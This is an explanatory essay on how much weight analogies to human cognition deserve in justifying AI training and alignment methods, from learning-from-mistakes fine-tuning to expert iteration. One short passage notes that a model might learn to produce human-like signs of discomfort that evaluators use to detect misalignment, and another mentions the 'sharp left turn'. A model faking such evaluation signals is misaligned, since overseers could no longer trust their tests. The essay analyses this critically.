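# How much weight cognitive science analogies deserve in justifying AI alignment methods

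## What a cognitive science argument for a training method claims

Cognitive science is the study of how people perceive, learn, reason and choose. Builders of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have borrowed from it since the 1950s. Researchers who train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often support a method by pointing out that people think, learn or grow up in a similar way. This is an analogy argument, which concludes that a training method will work, or works for a given reason, because something similar is true of people. People are the source of the analogy, the better known case, and the AI system is the target, the case the argument is about. Such arguments appear both in work on making models more capable and in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend.

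### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how AI research uses psychology, divides training into two stages. In pretraining, software compares the model's prediction at each position in an enormous body of text with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no special tendency to answer questions or follow instructions.

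Post-training supplies that tendency. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. Each output the model produces receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on the preferences of human raters, who compare answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then use its scores to train the language model on far more prompts than the raters could read.

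### Three claims in one argument

An, Ma and colleagues (2023) give a short example of an argument by analogy in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*. They wanted language models to do better on mathematics problems. Their abstract describes a student who fails to solve a problem, then learns from the mistake and how to correct it. "Mimicking this error-driven learning process", they fine-tuned models on pairs of mistakes and corrections. They collected wrong solutions from various language models and had GPT-4 find the faulty step, explain the reason for the mistake and correct the solution. They concluded that models have significant potential to improve by learning from their mistakes.

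The passage about the student makes three claims without separating them. The first is that students get better at mathematics by finding out where they went wrong and how to put it right. The second is that fine-tuning on the pairs does to a language model, in the respect that matters, what correction does to the student. The third is that the method raises scores because of this likeness. But every pair also contains a worked solution from GPT-4, and good worked solutions might raise scores even without a mistake beside them.

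Each claim needs its own evidence. Classroom studies can support the claim about people, but they don't show why a model improved. The likeness already looks loose in one detail, since a student works on his own mistakes, while An and colleagues gathered mistakes from several models. The model being trained may therefore have received corrections to errors it had never made. Perhaps that makes no difference, but we can't tell from the comparison with a student.

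A method can succeed even if any of the three claims is false. Suppose a team trains a model on law questions and repeats each day's examples at the end of that day. The team justifies this by saying that people remember best what they review just before sleep. The model's exam score rises from 60 to 70 per cent.

Suppose psychologists discover that the hour of bedtime revision makes no difference to people. The claim about people would be false, but the model's score would still be 70. Or suppose bedtime revision does help people, because the sleeping brain goes back over recent memories, but nothing similar happens in the model, whose parameters stay fixed overnight. The analogy would then fail, and the score would still be the same. Even if people do benefit and some later step in the training does resemble sleep, the whole ten-point gain may have come from showing each example twice,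 in which case a second showing at noon would have produced the same gain.

In every version the team still has its result but no longer has an explanation for it. The explanation matters because it affects what the team tries next. A team that credits sleep will spend the next month adjusting the timetable, while one that credits repetition will try a third showing. A method depends on a cognitive claim when it would work less well, or not at all, if the claim were false or the part built on it were removed. The law model's success does not depend on anything about sleep.

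### Ablations and matched baselines

Researchers mainly use two experimental designs to test whether a result depends on a particular part of a method. In an ablation, they remove or change that part to see how much of the result it produces. In the other design, they compare the method with a matched baseline, a system that gets the same data and computing budget but lacks the feature under test.

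If the team with the law model deleted the second showing, it would remove the repetition along with the timing. The score would fall back to 60, and the team might mistake this for proof that bedtime revision works. The team could isolate the effect of timing with a matched baseline, which is another model trained on the same examples, each shown twice, but with the second showing at a random hour.

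Learning from mistakes has been tested in both pretraining and fine-tuning. For *Physics of Language Models* (2024), researchers pretrained models on synthetic grade-school mathematics in which some solutions contained mistakes immediately followed by corrections. These models outperformed others trained on the same amount of error-free data, so the improvement came from the corrected mistakes and not from more text. The researchers also found that the stage of training matters. They recommend putting the mistakes into the pretraining data and strongly discourage using fine-tuning to teach a model to correct errors. An and colleagues added mistakes during fine-tuning, but with the somewhat different aim of improving mathematical reasoning in general. The analogy to a student doesn't help in choosing between the stages, because a student's education isn't divided this way.

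*No Need for Explanations* (2025) tested whether models need an account of what went wrong, which the comparison with a student makes seem essential. The researchers put examples of mistakes in the model's prompt, with corrective explanations in one condition and without them in the other. The models did better without the explanations. This technique, called in-context learning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the result is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, where GPT-4's explanations may still have helped An and colleagues. The researchers described the successful condition as implicit learning, the psychologists' term for picking up a skill by observation, without deliberately searching for the pattern. If the explanations had helped, the researchers could have called that explicit learning. The comparison with human learning fits either result, so it did not predict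 the one that occurred.

### Suggesting a method and justifying it

A comparison with people can suggest a training method. A researcher thinking about students might decide to train a model on corrected mistakes and run the experiment. The evidence for the method then comes from the experiment, regardless of where the idea came from. Researchers can also use a comparison to justify a method, as a reason to expect success before any test, as an explanation of a success, or as grounds for trusting the method in untested conditions. The three claims need to be true only when the comparison is used to justify the method.

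Both uses appear in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025), which argues that the field relies too heavily on human-like assumptions. The paper accepts human comparison as "a source of inspiration". It also reports the stronger view that human cognition is "a proven template for intelligence" and therefore a valuable guide for AI development. Using human cognition as a template requires proof that using it as inspiration does not, because what works in humans may depend on features the model lacks, such as a body and a childhood.

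Jiang and colleagues criticise the way researchers often turn to psychology only after seeing the results. Their example is attention, which is also the name of a component in the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Some researchers explain the behaviour of these models by appeal to human attention, but the component calculates similarity scores by a fixed procedure, while human attention involves complex processes. An explanation fitted to outputs already seen also yields no prediction about new ones. Jiang and colleagues recommend building clear psychological hypotheses into the design of an experiment. Because the results could show such a hypothesis to be wrong, it is informative when they don't.

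### A likeness to people, or people in the system

An and colleagues use psychology as an analogy, so what is true of students is relevant to the model only if the model resembles students. Psychology has a different role in RLHF, because people are part of the training system. Ibrahim and Cheng observe that popular alignment methods, including RLHF, often rely on human preferences and values as reference points for shaping a model's behaviour. Facts about how raters judge therefore describe the source of the reward.

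Suppose raters tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. The reward model will then give long answers high scores, and reinforcement learning will make the language model's answers longer. This inference doesn't require the model to resemble a person. It depends on whether raters have this tendency and whether training passes it on, and both are easier to settle than a claim of resemblance.

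The same psychological finding can support two kinds of argument. For example, people generally feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. One developer might cite this as a reason to build the same asymmetry into a model, reasoning that what serves people will also serve the model. Another might cite it to interpret what raters meant when they marked an answer as bad. Evidence that models differ greatly from people would weaken only the first argument.

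### How common human comparisons and human wording are

Jiang and colleagues examined 3,962 papers on language models from seven leading venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024, and found that 1,006 of them, about a quarter, cited at least one psychology publication. Dual-process theories, which divide human thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, effortful ones, drew the most citations, 434. These figures overstate the number of analogies, because some of the citations are for statistical methods and involve no comparison with a mind. The two most-cited publications, by Fleiss and Cohen, present measures of how far raters agree with one another.

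*A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes "a rising consensus that psychology is essential" for capturing human-like cognition, behaviour and interaction. But reproducing human-like qualities is one goal among several, and a developer who only wants correct proofs or safe conduct may not need it.

Papers that cite a lot of psychology may still misread it. Jiang and colleagues examined AI papers that draw on theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. They found that some authors stretched the concept too far, cited only the famous studies, misreported findings, or relied on other AI papers' summaries of the psychology. Some treated tests of whether a child understands that another person holds a false belief as equivalent to tests of beliefs about beliefs, which psychologists keep separate because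 the reasoning is harder. Such errors weaken an argument by analogy even if its claims about the model are correct.

Ibrahim and Cheng measured something broader, the wording of abstracts. They adapted AnthroScore, a measure from Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*. It starts with a sentence about a technical object, for example one in which a system "must decide" whether to accept a job. Software blanks out the words for the system, and a language model called RoBERTa estimates how probable various pronouns are in the gap. The score is a logarithm:

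A = ln (probability of a human pronoun ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun)

Human pronouns include "he" and "she", and the non-human pronoun is mainly "it". A score of 0 means that both kinds are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a non-human one. The average score in a random sample was −3.28, or odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of "it". To check the measure, two of its inventors labelled 400 sentences for anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to non-human things) without seeing the scores. The sentences they marked as anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores.

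Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above 0. They applied this rule to 158,847 abstracts of computer science papers on arXiv that mentioned a "system", "network" or "model". The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

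A one-sentence threshold is low, and ordinary technical English can meet it. Cheng and colleagues found that "learn", "train" and "achieve" were among the verbs typical of high-scoring sentences on arXiv, yet "achieve" was typical of low-scoring sentences in their other collection, of computational linguistics abstracts. Most importantly, the measure scores only wording. An author who writes that a model "learns" may have taken nothing from the study of human learning, and the rising share does not show that the wording shaped any method.

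The suspicion that a word can stand in for evidence is older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott's paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" ridiculed what he called wishful mnemonics. Paine (2009), in a blog post also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, summarizes these as names for what the programmer would like a program to do, not for what it does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the central passage, in which McDermott says that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question". He should call it G0034 and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

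*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, repeats an example from Drew McDermott. A program stores the idea that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second label is renamed G1073, the program works exactly as before, but the link "looks much more dubious". Mitchell extends this warning about names to tests. By 2021 the best programs had outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and this was followed by headlines about machines that understood language, although the test covered only a very limited version of that ability.

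McDermott's renaming can be applied to training methods as well. If the method of An and colleagues were called G0034 and described only as fine-tuning on wrong solutions paired with GPT-4's corrections, its scores would be the same, but the comparison to a human student would be gone. An argument that relies on that comparison has to supply evidence about how students learn and what they have in common with the model.

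## When an argument from analogy carries weight

An argument from analogy uses known similarities between a source and a target to infer a further similarity. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to explain what makes some of these arguments better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for identifying the valid ones. Philosophers have had more success explaining why particular arguments fail.

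### Likenesses and the links between them

In 1843, John Stuart Mill proposed judging an analogy by counting shared properties. If two things agree in nine properties out of ten, he reasoned, the probability that they agree in any other property is 0.9. But there is no standard way to count properties. A student and a language model both make mistakes, receive corrections and improve, which an advocate of the analogy can count as three similarities and a critic as one. Many similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but the shared logical rules give no reason to think that congruent line segments do.

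In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, the likenesses between source and target, from vertical relations, which connect the features within each. A tally of likenesses leaves out the vertical relations. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. He listed many horizontal relations but no vertical ones, since he gave no reason to think that moons or rotation produce life on Earth.

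Hesse set three requirements for an argument from analogy. The source and target must share observable properties. Within the source, a causal relation must connect those properties to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. The target must also not lack anything essential to that relation. Physicists once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. The quantity of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and when physicists found that this isn't true of heat, the analogy failed the third requirement.

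An argument from analogy can probably carry weight without a known causal connection between the shared properties and the predicted one. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed rods attract the fluid, so he predicted that they would attract lightning. He knew of no causal connection, only that the properties occurred together in the fluid, but his prediction was correct. He also wrote "Let the experiment be made" at the end of his list, because he wanted the prediction tested.

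The psychologist Dedre Gentner looks for the strength of an analogy in its structure. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. People often think of electric current as water in a pipe, and the two obey equations of the same form:

voltage difference = current × resistance

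pressure difference = rate of flow × a constant

Gentner's principle of systematicity is that people prefer to carry over a connected system of relations over separate facts. Carrying the system over doesn't make it true of the target. She adds that the resulting inferences must not contradict what is already known about the target and should be relevant to the reasoner's goal, if there is one.

Critics of structure mapping reply that a closer structural match can make a worse argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold hinders life, and ancient Mars was probably more hospitable.

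Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, begins with the vertical relations. His first condition is that the arguer state how the known similarities connect, in the source, to the feature he wants to carry over. His second is that there be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it. For example, a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, so perhaps a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area. To test this analogy, Bartha would list everything the proof about rectangles uses and check whether any of it lacks a counterpart in three dimensions, rather than count the similarities between rectangles and boxes.

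The same procedure applies to the comparison between a student and the model that An and colleagues trained on corrected mistakes. Correction may help students because they give up a faulty procedure of their own once they see where it goes wrong. If so, it matters a great deal that many of the mistakes were not the model's own. Correction may instead help because any learner benefits from seeing a wrong step beside the right one, in which case the origin of the mistakes doesn't matter. Until someone states why correction helps, a critic can't tell which differences between the student and the model matter to the analogy.

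John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can replace this work. He holds that every good analogy rests on local facts. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and inferred that they were mountain tops. The inference was sound because light and shadow behave the same way on the moon as on Earth. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal schema exists. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* treats the inference as relying on a background hypothesis that links the two sets of properties, and confidence in the conclusion depends directly on confidence in that hypothesis. When a developer compares a model to a child, the background hypothesis is a claim about learning broad enough to cover both.

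### Comparing mechanisms

Medical researchers face the same difficulty whenever they test a substance on animals. To know that a rat is a suitable stand-in for a person, they would have to know that the substance acts the same way in both. But if they already knew how it acts in people, they wouldn't need the rat. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

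His solution is comparative process tracing, which *Models and mechanisms* also proposes for extrapolating from animals to people. Researchers first work out the stages that lead from cause to effect in the animal. They then compare the animal with humans only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. Late stages are especially useful to compare because differences earlier in the process should show up there.

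Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but experimenters did not find the same effect in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but this might have another cause, and a controlled trial on people would be unethical. So researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. In rat liver cells, a product of the poison attached to DNA, and these cells had an unusually high rate of one particular mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore a better model for people than the mouse, even though nobody had traced the whole process in a living person.

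Human cells also contained more of the DNA-bound product than rat cells did, which suggests that the effect in people is at least as large as in rats. Trott notes a weakness in this comparison because the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals.

Someone who claims that a model learns like a child could proceed in the same way. Likely differences include what the learner starts with, what kind of signal changes it, and whether it keeps changing while in use. Developers can inspect all three in a model.

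The circle is less of a problem for AI than for medicine in one respect, because developers can usually run the experiment on the target itself. Once they have, the human parallel adds little. But they can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet, or safely test how a system would behave with real power over people. Comparisons with people are most tempting in these cases, and also hardest to check.

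Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system it acts on. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first most villagers gained. But landowners then needed combine harvesters to clear the first crop in time for the second. Labourers' wages fell, and landowners stopped providing the feasts and harvest bonuses they had used to secure workers. A description of the village that was accurate before the project would have been wrong afterwards. Training is also an intervention, so a model that resembles people in some respect after pretraining may no longer do so after reinforcement learning.

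### How far a parallel should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can show how much difference a human parallel ought to make. Its simplest version uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is the share of working methods that have a human parallel, divided by the share of failing methods that have one. If the shares are equal, the ratio is 1, and finding a parallel gives us no evidence about whether a method works.

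Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new training method has a 20% chance of working, or odds of 0.25. Suppose also that a researcher who looks for a human parallel can find one for 90% of working methods and 80% of failing ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so finding a parallel raises the odds to about 0.28, a probability of about 22%.

Now suppose that the researcher must name a specific parallel before the experiment, including the link that is supposed to make the method work, and that such a parallel fits 60% of working methods and 15% of failing ones. The ratio is 4, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1, and the chance that the method works rises to 50%. The same arithmetic for 1,000 methods looks like this:

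| | Any parallel, found afterwards | Specific parallel, stated in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fits among the 200 working methods | 180 | 120 |
| Fits among the 800 failing methods | 640 | 120 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 4 |
| Chance that a method with the parallel works | 22% | 50% |

The specific parallel fits fewer working methods than the loose one, but it is stronger evidence because it fits far fewer failing ones. If it turns out not to fit a method, that method's chance of success drops from 20% to about 11%.

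One problem with applying Bayes' rule to analogies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an argument from analogy often contains only facts the reasoner already knew, and under the rule old evidence doesn't change a probability. Some philosophers respond that analogies should help set the starting probability, which only new observations should then change. A developer who already had children's learning in mind when he chose a starting probability of 20% has counted it once, and shouldn't count it again to reach 22%.

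### Why parallels are easy to find

A search through psychology could easily produce the figure of 80% for failing methods, though it may look too high. Suppose that each of the vast number of published findings in psychology has a 5% chance of resembling a given training method by accident. A researcher who considers 40 unrelated findings then has an 87% chance of finding at least one that fits, since 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ is about 0.87. Some findings also come in opposing pairs, such as implicit and explicit learning, so one or the other fits whatever the method is.

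People recall an analogous case more readily when it looks similar on the surface than when it shares only an underlying structure. Gentner reports an experiment in which people who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* tried to persuade someone about new situations with the same underlying structure as the films. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when it did not. Experts are better at recalling cases that share only a structure, but describing a program as "learning" or "paying attention" creates a surface likeness that may remind even an expert of a human case with a quite different mechanism.

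People who argue by analogy also choose their comparisons with a conclusion in mind. In debates about AI risk, someone who expects trouble may compare an AI system to a chimpanzee that is charming when young but attacks its keeper once grown. Critics have asked why the comparison shouldn't be to a golden retriever. People raise both animals, and the choice between them determines the conclusion. Someone who wanted to use animals as evidence would have to list all the species that people have tried to raise, including those that weaken the argument, and count how often things went badly.

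Publication adds another bias, because researchers seldom publish methods that failed. Suppose they publish all the working methods in the table and one in twenty of the failing ones. A reader who collects the published methods with a loose human parallel will find 180 successes and 32 failures, an apparent success rate of 85% when the true rate is 22%. Methods without a parallel would also look much too successful, but a reader interested in psychology may never collect those.

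### People as the known example

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope hold that people are the best available evidence on how values form in a learner. People come to care about things in the world, such as their families, and something in the way they develop must cause this. The question of how it happens therefore certainly has an answer, whereas the question of how to give values to an idealized agent that exists only on paper may not have one.

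A common objection to using human minds as a model for alignment is that people often treat the weak badly, which is worrying if AI systems become much more powerful than we are. Defenders reply that some people do care about animals, and that until we know why, we can't say whether the same cause would work in a more powerful mind. No bird can lift a ton, but cargo planes fly on the same principles, and engineers did not have to repeat evolution to use them. Defenders also see promise in how much people differ. Picking the kindest person in a thousand takes about ten bits of selection, or ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If so little selection makes a noticeable difference, they argue, the underlying process could be improved.

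This is a good reason to study the mechanism in people, but it doesn't establish that a model has the same mechanism. Pope himself rejects a rival analogy for a similar reason. Some researchers predict from human evolution that the abilities of AI systems will suddenly outrun their alignment, which they call the sharp left turn. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in other species death wipes out what each generation has learned, so only genes carry information forward. Human culture removed that limit. The rapid rise of our species is therefore a poor guide to AI training unless developers work under a similar limit.

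Turner and Pope's view would lose support if developmental research showed that human values depend heavily on inborn circuits with no counterpart in AI training. It would also lose support if models given similar rewards and experiences kept acquiring quite different values.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes humans as the only known agents capable of general intelligence, and says they can also cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore the world safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. These abilities depend on the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, so neuroscientists who uncover how those work may be able to give AI systems the same abilities. The paper evaluates proposals that range from simulating whole brains to fine-tuning AI systems on recordings of brain activity. This fine-tuning relies less on analogy than most borrowing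 from psychology does, because the system is trained directly on data from people's brains.

They anticipate the objection that people wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate. In response, they propose copying only the useful properties, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation. That requires knowing which features of the brain produce those properties, and they concede that it is "very difficult to forecast which properties of the brain are truly critical" for safety. In Bartha's terms, they have a source with the desired feature but can't yet state the link. To avoid missing something important, they propose studying the brain at several levels at once, from the task it solves to the algorithm it uses and the cells that carry it out.

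People may also behave safely partly because of influences outside the brain. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain unconstrained by social norms and institutions. Mineault and colleagues mention that people form societies that discourage harmful acts, but they attribute this capacity partly to the brain. If people behaved much worse whenever courts, neighbours and employers had no influence over them, copying the brain alone would be a less promising route to safety. Failures in direct tests would also count against the programme, for instance if networks fine-tuned on brain data proved no more robust than matched baselines trained on other data.

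### General methods and the appeal to animals

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, draws a different conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson." According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), the essay's principle is that simple algorithms with massive computation outperform systems built on encoded domain knowledge. Sutton points to chess, where programs that relied on deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game, and to Go, where something similar happened later. He also cites speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook systems that drew on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Each time, building in human knowledge helped in the short run and pleased the researchers, but it became an obstacle as computers grew faster, because the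 hand-built methods, unlike the general ones, could not use the extra computation.

This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to build human ways of thinking into a training method. A gain at today's scale may disappear at a larger one, and comparing the method with a matched baseline at a single scale would not reveal this. But Sutton is also extrapolating, from past fields to future ones, and a list of famous successes may suffer from the same selection effects that make human parallels look more successful than they are. A method with built-in human structure would be evidence against him if it kept its advantage over a general method as the computing budget for both grew many times over.

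Sutton does make comparisons with living things, however. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a dead end. Patel's summary in *Richard Sutton* is that these models can't learn on the job, and that a new architecture would allow an agent to learn as it goes, "like all humans, and indeed, like all animals". That wording is Patel's, and a week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) said that he now understood Sutton's view much better than he had during the conversation. But Sutton himself appealed to animals throughout the interview. According to the summary *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he argued that infants mainly experiment and do not imitate, that supervised learning (learning from examples of the right answer) doesn't occur in nature, and that understanding a squirrel would take us "almost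 all the way" to human-level AI.

The two positions are compatible. "The Bitter Lesson" warns against building the contents of human thought into AI systems, while the squirrel is supposed to show what a general learning method looks like. But the inference from "animals learn this way" to "AI systems should" is an argument from analogy and needs the same support as any other. Animals may lack supervised learning only because nature doesn't provide examples of correct answers, which developers can get from the internet.

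Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a related reply within days. He argued that evolution sets billions of parameters in an animal's brain before birth, an advantage that a reinforcement learning agent with random starting parameters lacks. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can give a model a head start by training it on internet documents. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", he wrote in a post that MarketNews reproduces. He still regards the bitter lesson as correct, though more as an ideal to pursue, and he thinks that language models lack several powerful ideas that developers could adapt from animals.

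Karpathy's reply is a good example of comparing mechanisms where they are likely to differ. Sutton looks at how an animal learns during its life, and Karpathy points to what it is born with. He also limits the comparison. His essay, as quoted in *The man who summoned ghosts*, describes language models as ghosts and suggests that they may be to animals what planes are to birds. Later that month he told Patel that he was very hesitant to take inspiration from brains, because "we're not actually running that process", a remark the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

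Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* recounts Patel's own objection to comparing pretraining with evolution. Evolution has to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so what it passes on must be closer to a learning algorithm than to knowledge itself, whereas pretraining fills a model with knowledge. Karpathy agreed that the compression in DNA is miraculous and that DNA contains learning algorithms, but replied that the aim is to build something useful, not an animal. That answer defends pretraining as engineering, but it weakens the claim that pretraining does the job of evolution.

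An experiment could do much to settle the dispute. If an agent became broadly competent from its own experience alone, without first imitating people, Karpathy's claim that developers need pretraining would be seriously weakened. If such agents kept failing while systems built on pretrained models learned continually and well, Sutton's forecast would be wrong, regardless of how squirrels learn. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is a somewhat milder judgment than calling them a dead end.

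### Too much reliance on human comparisons

Ibrahim and Cheng argue that research relies too heavily on human comparisons. They credit these comparisons with advances such as chain-of-thought prompting, and accept that some human framing may be inevitable for systems that learn from human text and talk to people. But they think researchers too often assume that human-like methods are best for training, that safe models must reason about human values, that tests designed for people suit models, that human-like outputs reflect human-like intentions, and that using a chatbot resembles talking to a person. Each assumption can lead researchers to overlook alternatives that have no human counterpart, so Ibrahim and Cheng call for a "both-and" approach that explores those alternatives alongside human comparisons.

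One example is instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions and good responses. Ibrahim and Cheng cite work in which researchers left out the instructions and got the desired behaviour just as well on various tasks, which is close to an ablation of the human-like part. Their tokenization example is weaker. They count splitting text into pieces of words as a human-like approach and present raw bytes as the alternative. But byte-pair encoding, a common way of making the pieces, began as a data compression method, so its resemblance to human reading may be accidental.

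Developers train a model on text that expresses human-like traits, and evaluators then look for human-like signs, such as discomfort or hesitation, to judge whether the model is misaligned. These signs might reveal something about the model's internal state, or the model might have learned to produce them. The comparison with people has shaped both the training and the test, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the comparison is right.

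In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the spectrum of the light atoms give off for the patterns of a vibrating instrument. Because of this analogy, they spent many years looking for the wrong patterns, until quantum mechanics explained the spectrum in an entirely different way.

Ibrahim and Cheng's list of promising alternatives is also selective, so it can't show how often such alternatives fail. To establish that the field relies too much on human analogies, someone would have to put equal effort into human-inspired and other methods and compare their results with the same resources. If the human-inspired methods usually won, researchers would have good reason to keep preferring them.

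## One algorithm with and without its psychology: expert iteration

In 2017 two research teams in London independently invented nearly the same method for training a program to play board games. One team presented it as a copy of how people learn. The other justified it with mathematics that goes back to 1960, without using psychology. Their papers allow a historical comparison in which, unlike in an ablation, the method stays almost the same and only the argument for it changes.

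### How expert iteration works

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) use an algorithm they call expert iteration to train a program to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Black wins by linking the north and south edges with an unbroken line of stones, and White by linking east and west.

The program combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in one fast calculation. The search is slower. It simulates 10,000 continuations of the game, concentrates on the moves that have led to the most wins, and selects the move it has explored most often. Training repeats a cycle:

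1. The network plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The search analyses each position, usually finding better moves than the network would.
3. The researchers train a new network to imitate the search.
4. The new network guides the search, which makes the search stronger for the next round.

The network guides the search through the score that determines which move to simulate next:

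score = average result so far + bonus for rarely tried moves + 100 × network's probability ÷ (visits + 1)

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.3. Before any simulation, the last term is 30, far larger than an average result, which lies between 0 and 1. The term falls to 0.3 after 99 visits and to 0.01 after 2,999. The search therefore starts with the moves the network favours, then relies increasingly on the results of the simulated games.

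In the imitation step, the network learns to match the share of simulations that each move received. If the search spent 6,000 of its 10,000 simulations on one move and 3,000 on another, the targets are 0.6 and 0.3. Anthony and colleagues also trained a network only on the move the search finally chose. The comparison with people gave no reason to prefer either method. The two networks predicted the search's choices about equally well, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games).

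The first network learned by imitating a plain search that had no network to guide it. Choosing moves on its own, it won 87 of 162 games against that search. When the researchers used the network to guide the search, the guided version won 97% of games against the plain one. Consulting the network halved the speed of the search, but extra computing time explains little of the gain, since a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games.

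The 97% figure comes from a single round of guidance, so it doesn't show that repeating the cycle helps, but there is other evidence that it does. Late in training, networks playing without any search comfortably beat guided searches from earlier rounds. Anthony and colleagues also compared the full cycle with REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no search, starting both from the same network. Over five training runs, expert iteration reached stronger play sooner, with time measured in network calculations.

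The final program played MoHex 1.0, the latest publicly available version of a program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex uses hand-written methods to prove that certain moves are bad, while the new program started with only the rules. The new program won 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. The result is limited because the games used a small nine-by-nine board and the researchers had no access to MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 Elo points stronger than its predecessor on a larger board.

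### Do people learn by the same loop?

Anthony and colleagues begin their paper with dual-process theory. They compare the network to System 1, or intuition, and the search to System 2, or deliberate reasoning. They write that "humans learn by *thinking fast and slow*." In their account, a human player's intuitions pick out promising lines of play, and repeated deep study of those lines gradually improves the intuitions, which then make later analysis stronger.

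"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" cites the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Daniel Kahneman for the claim that people have two kinds of thinking, but it cites nobody for the claim that each kind improves the other. The algorithm copies this mutual improvement, and people could have two kinds of thinking without it.

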